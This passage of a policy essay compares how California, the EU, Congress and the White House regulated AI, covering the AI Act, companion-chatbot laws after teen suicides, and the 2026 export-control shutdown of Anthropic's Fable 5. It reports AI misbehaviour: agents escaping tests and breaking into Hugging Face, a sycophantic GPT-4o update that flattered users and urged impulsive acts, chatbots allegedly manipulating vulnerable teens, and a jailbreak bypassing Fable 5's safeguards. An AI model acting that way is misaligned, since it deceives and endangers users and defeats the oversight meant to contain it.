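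By June, Amodei had accepted part of this. He wrote that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules, including mandatory testing, and worried that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. He did not say that starting with disclosure had been a mistake.

Hashim's three years include a long period before anyone in California had proposed a law. According to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, both houses passed SB 1047 less than seven months after Wiener introduced it, by 48 votes to 16 and 30 to 9. Most of the later delay was deliberate. Newsom's veto and the expert group took a year, New York left another year between signing RAISE and enforcing it, and Illinois delayed its main duties by almost 18 months. A state can act quickly when it chooses to, as California did with SB 53, which took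 effect three months after Newsom signed it.

Even a quick second step may come late. Suppose California passes binding rules in 2027 and they take effect in January 2028, more than 13 months after the November recommendations. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks about seven times as long by then, and lawmakers would have written the rules using evidence about much weaker systems.

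The sequence also works only if disclosures persuade lawmakers to act. Amodei's main example of the evidence that made the risks undeniable is Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities Anthropic publicised to explain why it was withholding the model. The summer's most serious break-in became known because Hugging Face caught the intruders. SB 53 produced neither piece of evidence. The law may have encouraged companies to be more open in general, but so far lawmakers have learned more from Anthropic's voluntary announcement and Hugging Face's detection of the break-in than from SB 53.

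California still needed disclosure, because binding rules require inspectors who understand frontier models and records for them to inspect, and SB 53 has started to provide both. The mistake was to put off binding rules until the disclosure step was finished. A legislature could pass both at once, with binding duties that start when a stated event occurs, such as a model taking control of systems outside its test. It would have to choose the event in advance and might choose badly, but it would not need a new law before it could respond.

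Congress may slow the second step further with the Frontier AI Act, a bill that would stop states from making some AI laws for three years. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Three years is longer than the time between Wiener's introduction of SB 1047 and Newsom's recommendations for binding rules.

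## The EU AI Act and the chatbot laws: rules written before and after harm

The European Union passed binding rules without first collecting disclosures. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, so its officials had to guess what AI would become. American legislators, by contrast, passed no rules for companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or romantic partners, until a mother had gone to court over her son's death.

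### What the Commission foresaw in 2021

The Commission's proposal sorted AI by what people would use it for. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, marking exams, granting credit and policing. Companies would have to tell people when they were talking to a machine, and anyone who used AI to make a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) would have to label it. The proposal set no new rules for most other AI.

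Much of this was good forecasting, as chatbots that could pass for people and convincing fake pictures were common within a few years. But the scheme relied on every system having a particular intended purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. The same model can be used to mark an essay, attack a network or console a lonely teenager. Under the proposal, the developer of such a model would usually have had no duties. A company that built a hiring tool on the model would have had them instead, although it had not trained the model and could not easily find out how it worked.

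National governments began discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, they agreed to a position extending some high-risk duties to these systems. The European Parliament added separate duties for the underlying models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then resisted these duties, preferring codes of conduct that developers would apply to themselves. The compromise of December 2023 set binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk".

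When enforcement of those duties began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that "Europe anticipated this development", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The law the EU passed in 2024 did, but the Commission's original proposal had no chapter on such models. Legislators added one after ChatGPT's release revealed the gap, which they could do only because the bill was still under negotiation. If the EU had passed the Act within a year of the proposal, it would have had to amend it almost immediately.

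### Duties that start at 10^25 calculations

The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The smallest computing cluster that SB 1047 would have regulated could reach the EU threshold in about 28 hours.

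A developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model lacks these abilities despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of what it can do or how many people use it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new statute. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 would miss small but dangerous models therefore applies much less to the Act.

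The definition has a different flaw, which is that it compares each model with the most advanced ones available. As better models come out, an older model stops meeting the definition even though it is just as dangerous as before.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers these developers must address, including nuclear and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Legislators mentioned control problems in the Act's 2024 text, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging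 Face.

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that defines how much risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, a report justifying the release. It does not have to wait for the office to approve the report.

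Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the code "unworkable" while the experts were still drafting it, according to Mobile World Live's *EU forges ahead with controversial AI laws*.

The Commission can revise a code more easily than a statute, which partly answers Amodei's worry about fixed lists of precautions. A developer still sets its own level of acceptable risk, but the Commission, unlike the Illinois auditors, can decide that a weak framework breaches the law.

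The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If what OpenAI discovered on 5 July 2026 had counted as such a breach, its report would have been due on 10 July, a day before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. It probably did not count, because the Act excludes testing.

### Four months of questions

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require changes and impose fines. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) notes. Anthropic opposed this kind of pre-harm enforcement in California.

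The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20bn that is €600m, while SB 53 allows at most $1m per violation. In the earlier example, a developer could save $60m by releasing a model without further tests. A fine of 3 per cent, if it were certain to be imposed, would exceed that saving for any company with a turnover of more than $2bn.

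The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The attack on Hugging Face ended 20 days before that year was over. The AI Office sent developers its first formal questions fairly soon after the year ended, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

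In September a Commission spokesman linked its questions to incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, and said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in November: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

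The Commission can ask such questions because both companies also sell models in Europe. It is much less clear that the Commission could fine a company for a break-in by a model that had never gone on sale. Up to the start of December, outsiders could see no enforcement beyond questions.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The Commission says it is setting up secure environments to test models itself, but it will have to run them better than AISI and the companies ran theirs that summer.

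### The high-risk duties that slipped

The duties that the Commission planned most carefully in 2021 are taking the longest to come into effect. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The law also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028.

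The technical standards describing how companies could comply were late, and some of the paperwork is still unfinished. In November 2026 the Commission was collecting comments, due by 15 January 2027, on a draft form for assessing how a high-risk system affects people's rights. The Commission had correctly predicted which uses of AI would matter, but companies could not act on that prediction without instructions.

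The first of these duties will take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal. An applicant whom a faulty program rejects in 2027 will have to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data. But companies avoided paying to meet requirements that nobody had yet explained. Both the harm to applicants and the companies' savings are hard to measure, partly because most rejected applicants never learn why a program turned them down.

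### Deaths, lawsuits and the first chatbot laws

An early warning of the danger from chatbots came in March 2023, when the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. The table shows what followed, mostly in the United States.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Juliana Peralta, 13, dies by suicide |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer, 14, dies by suicide |
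| October 2024 | Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sues Character Technologies and Google |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, 16, dies by suicide |
| May 2025 | A federal judge refuses to dismiss Garcia's case |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243, on companion chatbots |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect, and Garcia agrees to settle |
| April 2026 | A Senate committee approves a ban on companion chatbots for minors |
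| October 2026 | The parents of Mathias Habib, 15, sue OpenAI |

Both Peralta and Setzer used Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. Garcia's complaint alleges that the company designed the app to manipulate users and that the app "misrepresents itself as a real person" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Peralta's family alleges that a character called Hero isolated her from her relatives. They sued almost two years after she died. Shavell's point that victims must first connect their loss with its cause applies here, since none of these parents knew what their children were discussing (Nhando, 2026, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*).

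The families suing OpenAI make similar claims about ChatGPT. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm as he wrote them, some with more than 90 per cent confidence, but that ChatGPT never ended a conversation or alerted them. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services more than 100 times. It denies causing his death and blames his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the Habib family says that Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody warned them.

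These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths. The most important decision so far came from Judge Anne Conway on 21 May 2025, after Character Technologies asked her to dismiss Garcia's case, partly because the American constitution protects free speech. At that stage, a judge assumes the complaint is true and decides only whether the law would then allow a claim.

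Conway held that the app was a product, so its maker could be liable for defects in its design, though not for the ideas its characters expressed. She was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center, but accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive it. She also let the claims against Google proceed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had contributed to Setzer's death.

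Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, doubts that we can learn much from such early victories. They may give plaintiffs false hope, he writes, or lawyers may eventually sue the AI industry out of existence. This uncertainty is a drawback of relying on courts. Three years after Peralta died, neither parents nor developers knew what the law required of a chatbot talking to a suicidal child. But the lawsuits revealed details that companies had not published, such as the flagged messages, and gave legislators a reason to act.

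### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, bars operators from letting companion chatbots talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

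The law took effect on 1 January 2026, about 33 months after the Belgian report, 22 months after Setzer's death and 14 months after Garcia sued. A similar but narrower New York law had taken effect two months earlier.

SB 243's precise requirements, those that name an action such as the crisis referral, are its weakest. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, ChatGPT made the referral more than 100 times without preventing Raine's death. The law does not expressly require a chatbot to end a dangerous conversation or tell a parent about it. Its broader duty to prevent harmful content might require more, but operators write their own protocols. It is also debatable whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot, which the law defines partly by whether it can meet "a user's social needs".

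Legislators removed the best way to find out whether the protocols work. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits, with a public summary of the results. It also required operators to report how often users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject. The final law does not require audits, and some supporters withdrew their support because of the change. From July 2027, operators will report how many crisis referrals they made and describe their protocols. These reports will not show whether a high number of referrals means that the safeguard works well or that the chatbot is attracting, or even encouraging, people in distress.

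Congress has considered a much stricter rule. The GUARD Act would bar minors from companion chatbots and make their operators check users' ages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, after narrowing the age checks to companion chatbots, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). A ban is easy to understand, but adults would also have to prove their age, perhaps with an identity document that someone could steal. In August, more than 40 months after the Belgian report, a Senate committee advanced four more proposals on children's online safety, some of them covering chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, these would probably clash with a House package that several senators considered "toothless".

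The EU's AI Act already had a rule that might have helped. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that exploit a person's age or disability in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that deepened a child's dependence could fit that description, but so could many other products, and the wording makes it hard for an operator to tell where the limit is. In November 2026 the Act's advisory forum was still discussing whether to take up AI companions.

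### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Developers have their own checks for harmful behaviour, but OpenAI's failed in April 2025. On 24 April, the company began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

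OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's reinforcement learning, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

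The update then went through the usual checks. It did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which the company compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that harmed ordinary users by agreeing with them. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

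Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly identified flattery. Managers had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and they released the update. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers. The A/B test was an especially poor check because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the training had gone wrong by rewarding answers that users liked.

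By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the fault lasted about five days in all. The episode is a fair example of when acting after release is tolerable, because OpenAI had kept control of the weights and could correct the fault quickly. It would have been less tolerable if the update had pushed someone to suicide during those five days.

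The withdrawal of the April update was also meant only to reverse a sudden change for the worse. OpenAI returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o without settling whether the model had been safe before the update. Adam Raine had died two weeks before it was released, so his parents' claims concern earlier versions.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases, to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even small updates. It also said it would block a launch over a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. Its decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour is consistent with that promise. But outsiders do not know how often testers have raised doubts since 2025, or how often managers have overruled them. A law could require companies to record both. That would cost little, and legislators would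 not have to predict the next fault.

### A ban added after Grok

The Commission's 2021 proposal treated deepfakes mainly as deception, a problem that labels could solve. But a label does little for a woman whose photograph somebody has turned into pornography, because the picture can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake. This danger was already visible in 2021, as tools for digitally undressing people had been spreading since 2017, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

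The EU acted after Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, briefly let users make sexualised images of real people. According to Entrevue, there were millions of explicit images, including some of minors. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Legislators were already negotiating the Omnibus, a bill meant to simplify the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* that national governments added a ban on sexual deepfakes to their position at the last minute in March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia had threatened to block the bill. The ban took effect on 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal.

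The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the ban by selling a system for either purpose, and can also break it by selling a general image generator that predictably produces such material and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Users break it by using a system to make the material. Fines can reach €35m or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

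This rule is better than most above because it specifies an output that people can recognise and lets each developer decide how to prevent it. A developer can check its system before release by trying to bypass the safeguards. The definition still leaves gaps. The images that caused the outrage included fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, and such pictures may not show intimate parts.

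Enforcement started badly. On the first day, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce the Act, and 11 other countries had made temporary appointments. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

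The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission did use its powers over platforms on the first day, asking Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. That may achieve more than pursuing websites based outside Europe, because apps lose most of their users when people can't find them. The threat of a fine may be enough for large companies. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make them think harder about preventing abuse.

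### What the delays cost

Rules written before harm did not always take effect quickly. The table gives the number of whole months from a rule's proposal, or from the event that showed the need for it, to the date it took effect or became enforceable.

| Rule | Counted from | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |
| EU duty to reveal that a chatbot is a machine | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
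| EU safety duties for frontier models, with enforcement | ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2026 | 44 |
| California's SB 243 | Belgian report, March 2023 | January 2026 | 33 |
| EU ban on AI-made intimate images | Grok scandal, January 2026 | December 2026 | 11 |

The Commission proposed in 2021 that chatbots should identify themselves, almost four years before a California state senator introduced SB 243. Yet California's version of the duty took effect seven months before Europe's. Foreseeing the harm did not bring Europe's duty into force sooner, because Europe spent the extra time negotiating and then waiting for the deadlines it had set.

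The 11-month figure for the image ban understates the delay because it counts from the scandal. Counted from 2017, the delay was about nine years. Legislators could have written much the same ban in 2021, since they already knew about the tools and did not need to predict what later models would do. The delay left the victims of Grok's images without the ban's protection.

People could have foreseen the danger from companion chatbots too. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their statements into questions. California's SB 243 took effect 11 months after it was introduced. If California had introduced it when the Belgian case became public, then on the same schedule it would have taken effect around the end of February 2024, the month Setzer died and more than a year before Raine's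 death. Nobody can say that it would have saved either of them, but a crisis referral is more likely to help on an app that had never offered one than in a case like Raine's.

General-purpose models were much harder to foresee in 2021, so the EU benefited from still negotiating the Act in 2023. Its serious mistake came later, when it made developers' duties binding a year before the Commission could enforce them. The warnings inside OpenAI in May and June 2026 fell within that year. Earlier powers might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, given the Act's exclusion for testing, but the Commission could have asked OpenAI about its security before July instead of at the end of August.

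## How Washington controlled model releases in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the United States government forced two frontier AI models offline worldwide, seven weeks before the European Commission could enforce its rules on such models. The US had no statute on frontier AI, so the government used its power over exports. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

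### The order of 2 June

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order printed in the Federal Register, offers developers a voluntary arrangement. A developer may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

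The order defines a covered frontier model by its cyber capabilities, not by training compute or cost. Agencies must build a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it. Unlike compute, the test measures the dangerous ability itself. But a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot check whether the agency treats every company alike. The test also ignores other dangers, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

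Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, approved of the voluntary approach but feared that the government could "weaponize" so much discretion against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic. O'Brien (2026) reported this in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* on the day Trump signed the order, ten days before the government acted against Anthropic by other means.

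Under the order's licensing clause, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The clause does not remove powers that agencies hold under other laws, and a later clause expressly preserves them. Commerce could therefore use export law that month without breaching the order, although a company could reasonably have read the order as a promise that Commerce would not do so.

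Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) shows that the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, compared with up to 30 in the signed version. The draft was already voluntary and contained the same clause on licensing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical.

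Sacks won the shorter period while others in the discussions wanted to make the scheme compulsory, a source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The difference matters because a 90-day wait could use up most of the lead of a company only a few months ahead of its competitors.

The signed order changed little for the largest developers. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. The order brought in more agencies. It doesn't penalize companies that stay out, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) warns that they might find it harder to win government contracts or become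 trusted partners.

### Fable 5, from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the defensive programme Anthropic had set up when it withheld Mythos Preview.

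The government knew about the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that American officials, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and nobody had objected.

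Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround during a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies had called senior officials by Friday morning.

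On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company says officials telephoned at 1pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He prohibited the company from giving either model to a foreign national anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. By about 10pm both models were offline.

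Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks ended on Tuesday 16 June without a deal. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it too. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. The next day Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5, which had been available for little more than three days before the public lost access for more than 18 days.

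### What officials said and what others inferred

The government never published its reasons in full. The letter cited laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence service could use, but did not specify what was wrong with the models. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarises the explanation Sacks gave on X over the weekend. In July, Jeffrey Kessler answered questions in Congress (S&P Global, 2026). He heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department.

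| Question | Officials, on the record | Anthropic, on the record | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the government act? | Sacks cited a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards; Kessler cited the risk of spreading the model | It understood that officials had learned of a bypass | The National Security Agency wanted controls before Fable 5 came out |
| Could Anthropic have avoided the order? | Sacks said Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model | Officials described the bypass only verbally | Officials gave 90 minutes and no details |
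| What did Amazon do? | Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns | Amazon's researchers wrote the report on the bypass | Jassy told Bessent about it |
| Why did Americans lose access? | The letter restricted only foreign nationals | It could not check nationality in time | Officials had already asked for both models to come down |

Kessler said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He added that CAISI does such evaluations, but nobody has published one. The government could hardly have examined Amazon's technique thoroughly in the day between Jassy's call and the letter. But it could have assessed the underlying model earlier, because its agencies had followed Mythos since April.

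Distrust may also have played a part. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, say officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. SK Telecom, the company named in press reports, denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when officials asked. If these accounts are right, Amazon's warning explains why the government acted that Friday better than why its order was so sweeping.

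### The bypass and the repair

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive. She told Axios that the government's reaction was "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked what an ordinary defender would ask.

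This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique was safe, since someone else might have used it to get more dangerous results. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, while officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous abilities. Amazon has not published the report, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

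Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it now notifies the user, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The 99 per cent figure covers only Amazon's technique. If one attempt in 100 got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect the repeated attempts. Anthropic and many security specialists think no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that a public model must have no known bypass would keep every frontier model off the market.

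According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did say this about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the government could not have left Fable 5 running while Anthropic trained the classifier. But CAISI may have reached that view only after the shutdown, and Anthropic is the only source for it.

The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The method would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. Anthropic also promised the government earlier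 access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing.

### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

While Fable 5 was offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next release. On 24 June, Sam Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, quotes him as saying that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request came out of talks with the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office.

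Two days later, OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public. It said it had shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, was limiting it to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That describes telling the government who the customers are, rather than needing its approval for each one. If Altman's account to his staff was accurate, officials could block customers from buying a commercial product, with no published criteria for doing so.

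Altman accepted the need for testing but wrote on X, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to CNA. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step that would lead to wider availability within weeks, while the company and the administration worked out a repeatable process.

OpenAI's objection is fair. Testing a model gives officials evidence they can apply to every developer, but choosing its customers also lets them decide which bank or security company gets a powerful tool before its competitors. Anthropic had itself chosen the customers for Mythos Preview, which raised similar worries about favoured partners. A government that chooses customers can also reward its friends, and a company it turns down cannot simply go to another frontier developer if they are all under the same restriction.

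OpenAI agreed to all this without an order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. In July, Kessler said that companies outside the voluntary scheme knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". One person familiar with the events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime", and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also concluded that a company now needed permission to release a frontier model.

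### A power without a procedure

Lutnick's letter was anticipatory, since nobody had reported any harm from Fable 5. It was based on a demonstrated ability (the bypass) and a forecast of what foreign users might do with it. Unlike SB 1047 or the EU's AI Act, it applied no standard that Anthropic could have read beforehand.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the bureau uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. It relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that neither fits the letter well. The regulation concerns only particular countries, but the letter covered people from every country, including allies.

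A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Sending the weights abroad probably would, because the recipient would have the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. It also notes that a bill pending in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau lacked that power.

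Commerce's best reply is that foreign developers can train their own models on Fable 5's answers and so gain some of its abilities without the weights. The Harvard essay counters that, for ordinary software, export rules do not treat showing a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. The administration had also abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have controlled model weights directly.

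Lawyers disagreed about how much this weakened the order. Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

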